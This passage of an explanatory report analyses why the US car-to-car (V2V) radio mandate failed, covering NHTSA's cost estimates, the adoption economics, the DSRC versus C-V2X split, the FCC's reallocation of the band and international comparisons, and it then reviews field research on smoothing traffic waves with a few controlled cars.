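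The pilot showed that the system worked on ordinary roads with ordinary drivers. Radios from different suppliers exchanged messages, the security system ran with few problems, and cars issued warnings in the situations the designers intended. But the industry's published standards were so open to interpretation that devices built to them could not reliably communicate, and the participants had to write additional rules.

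However, NHTSA described the pilot as a test of whether the system worked, not necessarily how well. 2,800 vehicles would have very few serious crashes with one another in 18 months, so the pilot could not measure how many crashes V2V prevents. It also could not show whether people would buy the equipment, because the sponsor had put the vehicles in one small area so that they would meet often. An ordinary early buyer would rarely meet another equipped vehicle.

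To estimate how many crashes the warnings would prevent, researchers put drivers in a simulator. They used the pilot to check the simulator's assumptions, such as how quickly drivers react and how hard they brake. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), the notice that opened the rulemaking, acknowledged that the simulated traffic was simple, the weather was ideal, and nobody was on the phone or talking to a passenger. It also acknowledged that the simulator could not show how drivers would respond after months of warnings, some of them false.

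The agency published a report on the technology's readiness alongside the 2014 notice. It estimated that the technology would cost $341 to $350 per vehicle in 2020, falling to between $209 and $227 by 2058. It also estimated that once the whole fleet had V2V, the two warning programs might prevent 25,000 to 592,000 crashes and save 49 to 1,083 lives a year.

More than 900 comments followed. Carmakers were generally supportive and asked the government to set common operating rules, protect the radio band and require the devices in new cars. Asking for regulation makes sense if each company is willing to fit the equipment only when its competitors do. Carmakers also worried about liability, since a V2V warning relies on information from other companies' cars. NHTSA replied that these warnings were legally much like those from existing on-board systems.

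### Why no carmaker wanted to go first

In 2014, NHTSA argued for a mandate on the grounds that no single carmaker gains by building cars that can exchange safety messages when no other cars can. A company that installed the radios would raise its costs immediately without knowing whether its competitors would follow. Until they did, its customers would have little reason to pay extra.

The certificate system had the same problem. The agency doubted that any organisation would build one without predictable demand from the whole industry. But carmakers could not offer trustworthy messages without one, so carmakers and potential builders both had a reason to wait.

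In its 2017 proposal, NHTSA also argued that network externalities would keep V2V sales too low, because buyers overlook the safety they give to other V2V owners. It called this a classic collective action problem and concluded that V2V would not reach critical mass without a mandate.

The first part of this argument is hard to dispute. The conclusion is less certain, because a mandate is only one way of getting companies to move together. The proposal itself mentions a voluntary agreement, which the agency had announced in March 2016, in which carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard. But automatic braking works even if other cars lack it, so a company that kept its promise while others broke theirs would still have had a safer car to sell. If it had kept a similar promise on V2V, it would have paid for an expensive radio that had few other cars to communicate with.

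### Costs first, benefits later

The proposed rule covered new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Assuming a final rule in 2019, half of new vehicles would need V2V in 2021, three-quarters in 2022 and all of them in 2023. NHTSA gave these estimates for 2051, the thirtieth year:

| | Estimate for 2051 |
|---|---|
| Cost per new vehicle | $135–$301 |
| Total cost for the year | $2.2–5.0 billion |
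| Crashes prevented | 424,901–594,569 |
| Deaths prevented | 955–1,321 |
| Value of the harm avoided | $53–71 billion |

The cost range is wide mainly because it was unclear whether each car would need one radio or two. The figures leave out the value of other uses of the radio band, which the agency planned to add later. They are also less precise than they look. The crash estimate amounts to preventing roughly 40% to 56% of the intersection and left-turn crashes in the early 2010s, and it assumes drivers would respond to warnings much as they did in tests.

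It also relies on warning software. The proposal required only the radio and the messages, because NHTSA did not yet have test procedures for the warnings. NHTSA assumed that carmakers would add the two warning programs voluntarily, as quickly as they had adopted other safety technology. This is plausible, since the software costs very little once the radio is in the car. But a radio without warning software protects its owner only when the other car has the software.

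Even with perfect compliance, the benefits would have come slowly because people keep their cars for a long time. NHTSA expected it to take 15 to 20 years for the vast majority of vehicles to have V2V. To see how this delay affects a pairwise protocol, suppose that 6% of the fleet is replaced each year, the scrapped cars never have V2V, and new cars follow the proposed timetable.

| Year of the requirement | Share of cars with V2V | Share of meetings where both cars have it |
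|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 26% | 7% |
| 10 | 56% | 31% |
| 15 | 86% | 73% |

After five years, a quarter of all cars have the radio, but it can help in only one in fifteen encounters between two cars because both need one. After ten years, left turn assist covers 31% of left turns if every equipped car has it, but only about 15% if half of them do. New-car buyers pay the full cost from the start.

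This is why NHTSA did not expect the total benefits to exceed the total costs until between 2029 and 2032, or five or six years later in its most pessimistic scenario. The agency also compared the cost of equipping each year's new cars with the benefits over those cars' lifetimes. On that measure, equipping new cars would become worthwhile starting between about 2024 and 2026, because cars built from then on would spend most of their lives among other V2V cars. The earliest cars would not be worth equipping on that measure, even though the later cars' benefits depended on them.

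### Why NHTSA rejected a voluntary rule

Some commenters in 2014 preferred what the agency called an "if-equipped" standard. Carmakers could choose whether to install V2V, but any system they installed would have to follow common rules. This would have solved the compatibility problem at much lower cost, and nobody would have had to buy a radio when no other cars could communicate with it.

NHTSA rejected the idea for two reasons. Carmakers usually put new technology in their most expensive models first, so too few cars would have the radios for the warnings to be of much use. Companies would also have less reason to build a good security system for so few cars. Customers might then worry more about hacking and privacy, making carmakers even less willing to fit the radios.

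As evidence, the agency pointed to the slow voluntary spread of radar and camera systems. Those systems protected buyers from the first day, so buyers would presumably be even slower to pay for equipment that didn't. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they would never pay, or that a voluntary standard would be worse than none. NHTSA was not entirely sure either, and its 2017 proposal again asked for comments on the voluntary option, and for examples of networks that had succeeded or failed with and without a mandate.

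### The objections

Brock and Abate of George Washington University argued in a comment that networks such as the telephone and the fax machine had grown without mandates. NHTSA had already conceded in its 2014 notice that network goods sometimes develop quickly when left to the market. But it thought V2V was different because early buyers would get no benefit until enough cars in their area had it.

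The comparison with telephones is limited because telephones could spread through pairs of people who wanted to reach each other, while a driver can't arrange in advance which car will be behind the truck. The exceptions are places such as a mine or a port, where one company owns most of the vehicles.

Brock and Abate's point about large firms is stronger. A big carmaker can equip all its cars at once, and by NHTSA's figures it might not need to equip very many. If all 300 million vehicles had V2V, the annual benefits of $53–71 billion would come to roughly $180–240 per vehicle. When only some cars have V2V, the benefit to an owner who has it is roughly proportional to the share of other cars that have it. If the equipment costs $135–301 and lasts 15 years, it costs $9–20 a year, so it would pay for itself once about 4% to 11% of cars had it.

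The true figure is probably higher than this rough estimate, which assumes that every equipped car has the warning software and that buyers value their safety as highly as the government does. Buyers would also ignore the part of the savings that goes to insurers and other road users. Still, a threshold of around 10% is much easier to reach than the agency's argument suggests.

Cars are replaced slowly, so even that threshold is hard to reach. If a carmaker with a sixth of all sales fitted V2V to every car it sold, it would equip about 1% of the fleet each year. It would need 4 to 11 years to reach the threshold alone, while charging its customers for a feature that rarely worked. Three or four large companies together could reach it in a few years, so an industry agreement might have been a realistic alternative to a mandate, though the companies would still have needed the certificate system.

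The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objected instead that the rule would lock in one technology. NHTSA had itself asked in 2014 whether a mandate might impose the wrong standard or keep out something better. By 2017 it had concluded that DSRC was the only mature radio technology fast enough for crash warnings, but it would allow others that performed equally well and could exchange messages with DSRC radios.

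That opening was narrower than it sounds, because a new kind of radio usually can't talk directly to an old one. A carmaker that wanted to use something better would probably have had to fit DSRC as well. But without this condition, the country could have ended up with two sets of cars that couldn't exchange messages. Any mandate for a protocol of this kind has to risk either making better technology harder to adopt or splitting the fleet, and it is hard to say in advance which is worse. The fleet takes 15 to 20 years to turn over, so a wrong choice would be expensive to undo.

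Other commenters doubted that the country would still need V2V by the time it was widespread. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, suggested that on-board sensors might match V2V's range before most cars had it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that Google and Bosch were developing automated cars that did not depend on widespread V2V. NHTSA replied that the technologies work better together. This is convincing for a car hidden behind a truck, because longer-range radar still can't see through the truck, but less so for rear-end crashes, where sensors have a clear view and protect their owner immediately.

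### The carmakers that moved anyway

A few carmakers planned to install DSRC radios before there was a final rule. General Motors began fitting them to the Cadillac CTS, a luxury saloon, in 2017. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would start putting them in cars for the US market in 2021, but put the plan on hold in 2019. NHTSA had predicted that without a mandate, carmakers would start with a single expensive model, as General Motors did. A new CTS could exchange safety messages with other new CTSs, but with very few other vehicles on the road.

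## Why did the car-to-car requirement fail?

NHTSA never finished the rule it proposed in 2017. In the meantime, a rival radio standard appeared. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then gave more than half of the vehicle band to Wi-Fi and told everyone using the rest to switch to the rival standard. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023.

All of this did damage, but car-to-car messaging was already struggling. It has also spread slowly in Europe, China and Japan, where the politics were quite different. The most likely root cause is the one NHTSA identified in 2014, that no carmaker gains much by going first. The fight over standards and frequencies then forced the US to start again with a different radio.

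### The rule stalls

NHTSA published the proposal on 12 January 2017, eight days before Donald Trump replaced Barack Obama as president. The new administration wanted fewer regulations and moved the rule to its list of long-term actions before the end of the year. NHTSA said it had not made a final decision.

Industry opposition doesn't explain the delay. According to NHTSA's withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2023), the proposal drew 492 comments. More than 100 came from organisations, most of which broadly supported a mandate.

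Meanwhile, the mobile phone industry was developing an alternative called C-V2X. Work on the standards began in 2015. Although the C stands for "cellular", two C-V2X cars can exchange safety messages directly, without a phone mast. But a C-V2X radio can't communicate with a DSRC radio, so under NHTSA's proposal a carmaker that preferred C-V2X would probably have had to install both.

The carmakers disagreed about which technology to use. General Motors and Toyota had chosen DSRC, while Ford announced in January 2019 that it would put C-V2X in all its new US models from 2022. A few months later Toyota suspended its DSRC plan, citing too little commitment from the rest of the industry and too little federal support for keeping the band.

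### Fifteen thousand cars

The FCC first asked in 2013 whether Wi-Fi could share the vehicle band. In December 2019 it went further and proposed splitting the band in two. Its chairman said the band deserved a fresh look after "two decades of dormancy" (Pai, 2019, *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai*).

DSRC adoption was certainly low. Another commissioner, O'Rielly (2020), said in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* that just over 15,000 cars had ever had it, out of almost 275 million registered vehicles. Carmakers had sold only 3,000 of those cars commercially, and none were still on sale.

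If those 15,000 cars had been spread evenly across the country, about one in every 18,000 vehicles an owner encountered would also have had a radio. In encounters between any two vehicles, both would have had one about three times in a billion. No warning system, however good, could have shown a safety benefit at that rate.

"Two decades" is a little unfair to carmakers. The Ann Arbor pilot ended only in 2014, so they had a tested system for about five years before the FCC acted. They spent most of that time waiting to hear whether NHTSA would require it. Still, they released just one commercial model with the system in that period.

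### The carmakers' offer

On 23 April 2020 the main US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, offered a deal in *Auto Industry Unites Behind Safety Technology* (2020). The companies promised to install at least 5 million V2X radios on cars and roadside equipment within five years. The association said this was more than 50 times the number of devices then in use.

In its letter to the FCC, the association made the offer conditional on the regulator keeping all 75 megahertz for transport and letting C-V2X operate alongside DSRC (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2020). The 5 million radios would include those already in place.

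The FCC said "this is not an impressive commitment" in a statement quoted by the website techyes, noting that Americans had bought about 17 million new vehicles in each of the previous five years.

The arithmetic supports the FCC. Five million radios would have equipped about one in 17 new cars over five years, or 1.8% of all US vehicles, even if none had gone to roadside equipment. NHTSA's figures imply, very roughly, that the equipment starts to pay for itself once 4% to 11% of cars have it, so the pledge would have reached less than half the low end of that range. It would also have divided the radios between two standards that couldn't communicate with each other.

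But 1.8% would have been more than 300 times the number of cars already equipped to send car-to-car messages. Reaching it would also have given several large companies a reason to continue, and the offer included a deadline that the FCC could have enforced. A regulator that wanted car-to-car messages to succeed might have asked for a bigger promise. The FCC mainly cared about the best use of the band, and it doubted that vehicles would need all of it even if the promise was kept.

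The carmakers were also very late to agree among themselves. On 28 April, five days after the pledge and four months after the FCC had published its own plan, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Auto Industry Forms Consensus to Move Forward on Safety Spectrum Band Plan* (2020) announced a common position on how the two standards should share the band.

### The FCC splits the band

The FCC adopted its plan on 18 November 2020. FCC (2020) lists three commissioners as approving and two as concurring, so nobody voted against it. The order had two parts:

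- It opened the lower 45 megahertz to unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers, for indoor use. Vehicle systems had a year to leave.
- It kept the upper 30 megahertz for vehicles but required them to move from DSRC to C-V2X, on a date that the FCC would set later.

The FCC's *Second Report and Order* (2024) gives three reasons for the split. DSRC services had not materialised in 20 years, other technology already provided or could provide many of the planned safety features, and Wi-Fi would benefit greatly from the extra space. The 45 megahertz lies next to an existing Wi-Fi band, and together they are wide enough for the broad channels that the fastest Wi-Fi uses. O'Rielly expected most equipment to need only a quick software upgrade.

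The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, had objected repeatedly. In a letter published by House Transportation Committee Democrats (2021), the committee's chair complained that the FCC had not addressed the department's many technical concerns and warned that interference might leave vehicles with no usable frequencies.

Interference was the most serious technical objection. Wi-Fi routers leak some power into neighbouring frequencies. The 5G Automotive Association, which promotes C-V2X, calculated that the FCC's limits on this leakage would cut C-V2X's range by more than half compared with the limits the association wanted. Halving a 300-metre range would reduce the warning time for two cars meeting head-on at 60 mph from 5.6 seconds to 2.8.

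The FCC rejected this calculation in its *Order on Reconsideration* (2024). The association had assumed that each Wi-Fi device transmits 2% of the time, but data from 500,000 access points suggested 0.4%. It had also assumed that car radios would use only a twentieth of the power the rules allowed. Both corrections seem fair and make the association's figure look much too pessimistic. They don't show what the range would be beside a house with thin walls, which was the association's other worry.

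### The court challenge

Two transport groups, the Intelligent Transportation Society of America and the association of state highway officials, asked a federal appeals court to restore the lower 45 megahertz and lost on 12 August 2022. The opinion by Judge Walker (2022), in *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, helps test several popular accounts of what went wrong.

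A lack of room for safety messages probably doesn't explain why the requirement failed. The FCC left vehicles 30 megahertz, while the original plan had reserved only 20 of its 75 for avoiding crashes and protecting public safety. The FCC also cited a 2017 Department of Transportation analysis, which suggested that safety applications able to prevent a large share of crashes might need only 10 megahertz. The groups that challenged the FCC in court wanted the rest mostly for future services, such as more advanced automated driving, and the court accepted the FCC's view that these were too uncertain to justify reserving frequencies for them.

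The groups also argued that the FCC had ignored the carmakers' pledge. Walker replied that the pledge did not address the FCC's concern that even a fully developed system would not need the whole band. The FCC therefore had no duty to consider the pledge as an alternative.

The case also settled that the FCC had the final say over these frequencies. A 1998 law required it to consider the needs of vehicle communications and to consult the Department of Transportation, but did not give the department a veto. The government's road safety experts therefore had no legal power to keep the frequencies, even though they had spent years on a plan that depended on them. By the time of the hearing, the Justice Department had joined the FCC's defence on behalf of the whole executive branch.

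### Waiting for permission to switch

In its 2020 order, the FCC decided to replace DSRC, but its technical rules still required DSRC equipment. Carmakers could either install DSRC, which was due to be replaced, or seek special permission to use C-V2X.

A group of companies and road agencies asked for that permission on 13 December 2021 (FCC, 2023). They received it on 24 April 2023, more than 16 months later and 29 months after the order. *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023), a law firm's account, quotes the FCC's reasoning that refusing would "further entrench" DSRC, the technology it had decided to replace. The FCC had this concern even though almost nobody had installed DSRC equipment.

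NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023. The withdrawal notice gives two reasons: the arrival of C-V2X and the new rules for the band. All the technical requirements in the 2017 proposal relied on DSRC, as did NHTSA's estimates of how many crashes the system would prevent. The agency said it would need to do significant analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate, but it still thought the technology held "tremendous promise".

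These reasons explain why NHTSA could not adopt the 2017 text in 2023, but not why it didn't do so in 2018 or 2019, when the whole band was still available and DSRC was the only standard the FCC's rules allowed.

### Goals without a mandate

In August 2024 the Department of Transportation published a national deployment plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*. It aimed for V2X on 20% of the country's main highway network by 2028 and on all of it by 2036. In the 75 largest metropolitan areas, the targets were 25% of junctions with traffic lights by 2028 and 85% by 2036. The plan did not require anyone to meet these targets or to put radios in new cars.

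Three months later, the FCC set its final rules for C-V2X and gave DSRC two more years. Utah, one of the few states to have installed much DSRC equipment, told the FCC it would replace all its vehicle units. It wanted compensation from the companies that would profit from Wi-Fi in the lower part of the band. Utah's case shows why buyers wait when two standards compete. The state had bought early, chosen the only standard the rules then allowed, and would have to buy again.

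DSRC is due to end on 14 December 2026, when the permits for its roadside units end and the FCC deletes the units from its licences (FCC, 2025). New licences since February 2025 have covered only C-V2X. Nobody can remotely switch off the DSRC units in cars, but the FCC expects few to remain in use.

C-V2X was still at the demonstration stage in the second half of 2026. According to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, a $60 million federal programme is paying for sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Each site must prove that its system works before it receives money for the next phase. Texas held its demonstration on 14 July and Utah held its on 11 and 12 August, both including cars with factory-fitted radios. Arizona's was due later in the year. The department was also offering up to $5 million for prototypes of cars that use V2X messages to coordinate automated driving.

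These projects mostly connect cars to traffic lights. The demonstrations covered warnings that a driver was about to run a red light, green lights for emergency vehicles, and alerts about pedestrians. This change of strategy is sensible because one radio at a junction can serve every equipped car that passes, so even the first owner in town benefits immediately. If a share p of cars has the radio, a junction's radio can help a share p of the cars that approach it, while a car-to-car warning works in only p² of random encounters because both cars need the radio. At 2% adoption, that is one approach in 50 compared with one encounter in 2,500.

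Installing radios at junctions means funding thousands of local road agencies instead of coordinating carmakers, which is probably easier but still expensive. It also doesn't help a driver turning left at a junction without a radio.

### Two regulators, each with a reason to wait

NHTSA and the FCC each made decisions that were reasonable given what the other was doing, but together those decisions made it very hard for V2V to succeed.

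Few cars had the radios, partly because NHTSA had not required them. Low use gave the FCC a strong argument for reallocating the band. The threat of reallocation made carmakers less willing to install the radios, as Toyota said in 2019. It also made the mandate harder to finish. According to the withdrawal notice, about 20 automotive organisations commented on the FCC's plans to let other devices into the band and generally agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit its proposal if the rules for the band changed.

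In the earlier adoption model, doubt about whether the frequencies will remain usable raises the critical mass. With a cost of 3 and a benefit of 10p, the critical mass was 30%. If buyers believe the frequencies will remain usable only with probability s, the expected gain is 10sp − 3 and the critical mass becomes 0.3/s. At s = 0.5 it doubles to 60%. If s falls below 0.3, the radio isn't worth buying even if every other car has one.

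The numbers are invented, but the feedback loop was real because s depended on adoption. The FCC was much less likely to take frequencies away from a system in 50 million cars than from one in 15,000. High adoption would have protected the band and made further adoption safe, but adoption was low, which left the band vulnerable and made further adoption risky.

Either regulator could have ended the deadlock. If NHTSA had issued a final rule, the FCC would have known that tens of millions of radios were coming. A firm FCC guarantee of the spectrum would have given carmakers one less reason to hesitate, though probably not the main one, since they had installed almost no radios even before the FCC first raised the idea of sharing the spectrum in 2013.

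Mobility Engineering's *Automakers to Blame for Potential Loss of V2X Spectrum* argues that the industry "has only itself to blame". That may be true of the carmakers as a group, but each company had good commercial reasons to hold back. The 2020 pledge suggests that they could act together only once they were about to lose something.

### How far each explanation goes

The best evidence that V2V failed for lack of a mandate is the spread of automatic emergency braking. All 20 carmakers that promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking to nearly all their new cars had done so by the end of 2023. The same companies, selling to the same buyers in the same years, put V2V in almost none of their cars. The costs were not wildly different. The obvious difference is that automatic braking protects its owner even when no other car has it, which also made it easy for insurers and crash-test programmes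 to reward.

A mandate would have put V2V in many more cars. Suppose NHTSA had finished the rule in 2019 and carmakers had followed the proposed timetable from 2021. If 6% of the fleet were replaced each year, about 32% of cars would have V2V by the end of 2026, and both cars would have it in about 10% of encounters. That share is still modest after six years, but it would have made the FCC's case for taking the band much weaker. It is unclear whether the rule would have survived lawsuits and a hostile administration.

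**Rival standards.** C-V2X clearly contributed to the mandate's withdrawal, since NHTSA gave it as a reason. It probably also encouraged carmakers to wait from about 2017. But it can't explain the years before, when DSRC had no serious competitor and still made no progress.

O'Rielly thought the FCC was repeating its original mistake by writing a single technology into its rules. He would have let the industry choose, but he conceded that carmakers seemed unable to agree, which left the FCC "picking the winners and losers". He may be right that C-V2X will also become outdated, since the phone industry is already developing a version based on 5G. But if the FCC left the choice open, buyers would have reason to wait for as long as incompatible radios were competing.

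Wi-Fi companies badly wanted the frequencies that car-to-car radios would use. TTNews' *Carmakers Pledge 5 Million ‘Talking Cars’ in FCC Airwaves Bid* reports that cable companies backed the FCC's plan, while carmakers and state and federal transport officials opposed it. The timing must have helped the cable companies, because each household could benefit from the extra Wi-Fi within months without waiting for others, while drivers would wait years for enough other drivers to join in.

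The carmakers could fairly reply that 45 megahertz was a small gain for Wi-Fi, since the FCC had voted on the day of their pledge to open another 1,200 megahertz to it in the band just above theirs. The 45 megahertz was more useful than its size suggests, though, because it sat beside an existing Wi-Fi band. Car-to-car warnings were still possible without these frequencies, because the remaining 30 megahertz was enough for the basic messages. The forced change of radio did more harm than the loss of frequencies.

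Both the FCC and the court relied on the argument that radar, cameras and lidar now do much of what DSRC was meant to do, such as warning of nearby vehicles or objects, helping with merging between lanes, and emergency braking. This is true, but the case for the mandate rested mostly on left-turn and junction crashes where something may block a camera's view.

Sensors probably mattered more when people were choosing a car. A buyer with a few hundred dollars to spend on safety could get automatic braking that worked immediately, without other cars needing it too. Carmakers faced the same choice when assigning engineers. Sensors also reduced the benefit V2V could add for each owner, so V2V needed even more adopters before it was worth buying.

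More than 350 individuals commented on the 2017 proposal, and most raised concerns about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to radio waves. The commenters were not a representative sample, and some of their concerns were better founded than others. NHTSA did not give any of these concerns as a reason for withdrawing the rule, nor did the FCC give them as a reason for splitting the band. Public distrust might have become a serious problem if tens of millions of cars had started broadcasting their positions, but the project ended before that happened.

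### Europe

Europe nearly chose a standard in 2019. That March, the European Commission adopted technical rules for connected cars that favoured a Wi-Fi-based radio closely related to DSRC. The rules were an "if-equipped" standard, the option that NHTSA had rejected, so carmakers would not have had to install anything. Volkswagen and Renault supported the Wi-Fi approach, while BMW, Deutsche Telekom and other companies wanted room for C-V2X. National governments blocked the rules in July.

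Volkswagen installed the Wi-Fi-based radio anyway, starting at the end of 2019 with a new version of the Golf, then Europe's best-selling car. The radio was standard equipment on the Golf, and Volkswagen later added it to its electric models. NHTSA had expected carmakers to start with expensive models rather than an ordinary family car.

Volkswagen also chose messages that gave early Golf owners some benefit even when there were few other Golfs nearby. The Golf's system mainly warns of hazards ahead, such as a broken-down car, the end of a traffic jam or an approaching ambulance. If 1% of cars have the radio, a left-turn warning has only a 1% chance of working, because it depends on one particular car having it. But a queue of 100 cars has a 63% chance of including at least one with a radio, and one is enough to warn the equipped drivers coming up behind. Golf owners also benefit from radios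 that road operators in Austria and Germany have added, some of them on trailers that protect roadworks.

Volkswagen has put the radio in well over a million cars, far more than the American total. But even 3 million would be only about 1% of the roughly 250 million cars in the European Union, and most other carmakers have not installed the same radio.

Safety ratings give carmakers another reason to install car-to-car radios. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, now gives credit for warnings about hazards ahead. A good rating helps sell even the first car with a radio, so the credit acts like a small subsidy for early adopters. But carmakers can also deliver these warnings over the mobile phone network. That may improve safety, but it doesn't put more direct radios on the road, and a message sent through a distant server is less suited to preventing a crash two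 seconds away.

### China and Japan

China avoided the quarrel over standards. In 2018 the government reserved 20 megahertz for C-V2X, and it has since supported test zones, roadside equipment and, from 2024, a programme covering 20 cities. China's main crash-test programme added C-V2X scenarios in 2024, and several Chinese and foreign carmakers sell models with the radio. But the government has not required the radio in new cars, and at most a few per cent of new cars had it in 2024.

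Japan avoided the disputes over standards and Wi-Fi. Its system uses a band near 760 megahertz, where signals travel around corners better than at 5.9 gigahertz. Toyota, the country's largest carmaker, began selling it in 2015. By March 2018 the company had put it in more than 100,000 cars, over six times as many as ever had DSRC in the US. But that was less than 0.2% of Japan's roughly 60 million passenger cars. Toyota sold the system mainly as an option, and it is hard to persuade drivers to buy an option whose usefulness depends on other people buying it too.

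### What the comparison supports

Neither rival standards nor the loss of frequencies was probably the main cause of the American failure. China and Japan each settled on one standard early, and none of the three other regions gave most of the vehicle band to Wi-Fi. All three did better than the US, but direct car-to-car radio still spread to only a small minority of cars in each.

In all four places, owners gained little from a car-to-car radio until many other people had one, and no government required it. Sensors also improved in all four, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better sensors from the effect of having no mandate. The example of automatic braking suggests that the two worked together. Carmakers and buyers spent their money on safety equipment that worked immediately.

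The comparison shows that voluntary adoption can get further than NHTSA expected when a large carmaker fits the radio as standard and starts with messages that are useful at low adoption. Volkswagen did this without a binding standard and while a rival radio was still in contention. American carmakers could have tried the same thing in 2017, before the FCC had decided to split the band. A few million cars sending hazard warnings would have made it much harder to describe the band as dormant, even though they would not have prevented many left-turn crashes. Nobody has tried a mandate, so the comparison can't prove that one would have worked.

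## What does research on mixed traffic show about partial adoption?

In mixed traffic, automated or connected cars share the road with human-driven ones. Engineers expect this to last for decades, so many studies vary the share of cars that have adopted the technology, called the penetration rate, and measure delays, fuel use or near-misses. The results vary widely. In one experiment, a single controlled car eased a jam among about twenty drivers, but one design for a junction without traffic lights becomes unsafe with even one human driver.

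The difference comes mostly from what an equipped car needs from the cars around it. A car that only has to drive smoothly can help even when few other cars are equipped. When a car has to exchange messages with the car in front, both need the equipment, so most of the benefit comes late in adoption.

### How a jam forms from nothing

A stop-and-go wave starts when one driver on a busy road slows slightly. The driver behind notices about a second later and has to brake a little harder, and the next driver harder still, until somebody stops. Cars then pull away from the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

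Suppose each driver's changes in speed are 5% larger than those of the car ahead. A change of 1 km/h grows to 2.7 km/h after 20 cars and 11 km/h after 50. If one car cuts the change by 90%, it takes about 47 more cars for the change to return to its previous size. One such car in every 50 or so can therefore keep waves from building up. The 5% and 90% figures are invented, but they show why 2% of cars might be enough.

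### One controlled car on a ring

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the idea in Arizona. The researchers put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around, and told the drivers to behave as if in rush-hour traffic and close any gap that opened ahead. The track had no junctions or lane changes, so any wave had to come from the driving itself. One appeared 79 seconds into the first experiment.

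A computer then took control of one car's speed. It held the car at a steady speed close to the ring's average and slowed it only when the car ahead was too close. When the car ahead sped up, the controlled car let a gap open, which absorbed the next slowdown.

Stern and colleagues ran three versions. In one, an outside observer chose the computer's target speed. In another, a trained human driver did the same job without automation. In the third, the computer calculated the average speed itself.

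| Change after control began | Computer, speed chosen by observer | Trained human driver | Computer, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Fuel use | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14% | +10% | −2.5% |

The best result came at 7.5 metres per second, or 27 km/h. At 8 metres per second the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it had to brake, which started another wave.

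These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because they compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control. Each experiment lasted less than ten minutes. A ring also makes the wave easier to control, because all the other cars are soon behind the controlled one and nobody can overtake it. Still, the effect was large, and the version with a human driver shows that it depends on how the car moves, not on special equipment.

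### The test on a Tennessee motorway

CIRCLES, a research consortium led by four American universities, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 100 cars in the test worked.

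A central computer chose target speeds using commercial traffic data, which was about three minutes old, and reports that the test cars sent every second. It sent these speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. In 97 of the cars, a small on-board computer then electronically pressed the steering wheel buttons to adjust the car's own adaptive cruise control, a common feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

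The extra control was necessary because ordinary adaptive cruise control doesn't reliably calm traffic waves and can amplify them. A car with only the ordinary system therefore adds to the share of automated cars without necessarily helping the drivers behind it.

The researchers expected the test cars to make up 1–3% of traffic. Along about four miles of the road, 276 cameras recorded the path of every vehicle, so the team could compare traffic in front of a test car with traffic behind it. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for one car, a Toyota RAV4, as it passed through one traffic wave in the morning rush hour. The team compared speed variance, the average squared difference from the mean speed, behind the car with that among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead.

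| Cars behind the test car, up to | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 200 metres | −58% |
| 400 metres | −52% |
| 600 metres | −52% |
| 1,000 metres | −22% |
| 1,400 metres | +5% |

The waves started to come back after about 600 metres, which fits with each human driver adding a little to them. The gap between the 52% reduction and the ring result is larger than it looks, because the 52% is a fall in variance, which squares the differences. The spread of speeds fell by about 31%, compared with 81% on the ring.

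The evidence from this car is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one wave and traffic behind a car may differ from traffic ahead for reasons unrelated to the car. Hayat and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by looking at another lane without a test car, where the wave continued through the same stretch of road.

CIRCLES aimed to improve energy efficiency on the motorway by at least 10%. Researchers can't measure every passing car's fuel use directly, so they use energy models to estimate it from the car's movements. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) points out that the project's energy results depend heavily on how accurate those models are.

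More recent work suggests that the 10% goal was reasonable. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) calculated what more than 500,000 trips, recorded on the same motorway over 40 days, would have emitted with the waves smoothed out. Smoothing would have cut carbon dioxide by 9.8–14.1%, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29–36%. These figures estimate the potential reduction, not what the 100 cars achieved. The paper leaves it to future field tests to measure the benefit when many cars smooth traffic together.

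Simulations tend to show larger effects. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), three automated cars in a line of 20 reduced the line's total fuel use by 24%. But automated cars made up 15% of the traffic, and the simulated road had only one lane, so no driver could move into the gaps between cars.

### Why a few helpful cars may still not appear

Wave smoothing doesn't need a critical mass, since the first controlled car already helps. It can still fail to spread, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If all 21 cars on the ring shared the fuel saving equally, the owner of the controlled car would get less than 5% of it. On a motorway, the owner also has to put up with other drivers moving into the gap ahead.

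Lee and colleagues note that commercial systems mostly aim at safety and driver comfort, not at making the whole road more efficient. One would expect this if carmakers build what customers will pay for.

This problem is much easier to solve than the one NHTSA faced with car-to-car radios, because a subsidy for wave smoothing would bring benefits immediately. A road authority might get much of the benefit by paying a single taxi or delivery fleet to drive this way. Once there is a controlled car every few hundred metres, adding more probably does little, because little of the wave is left.

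### Following closely takes two equipped cars

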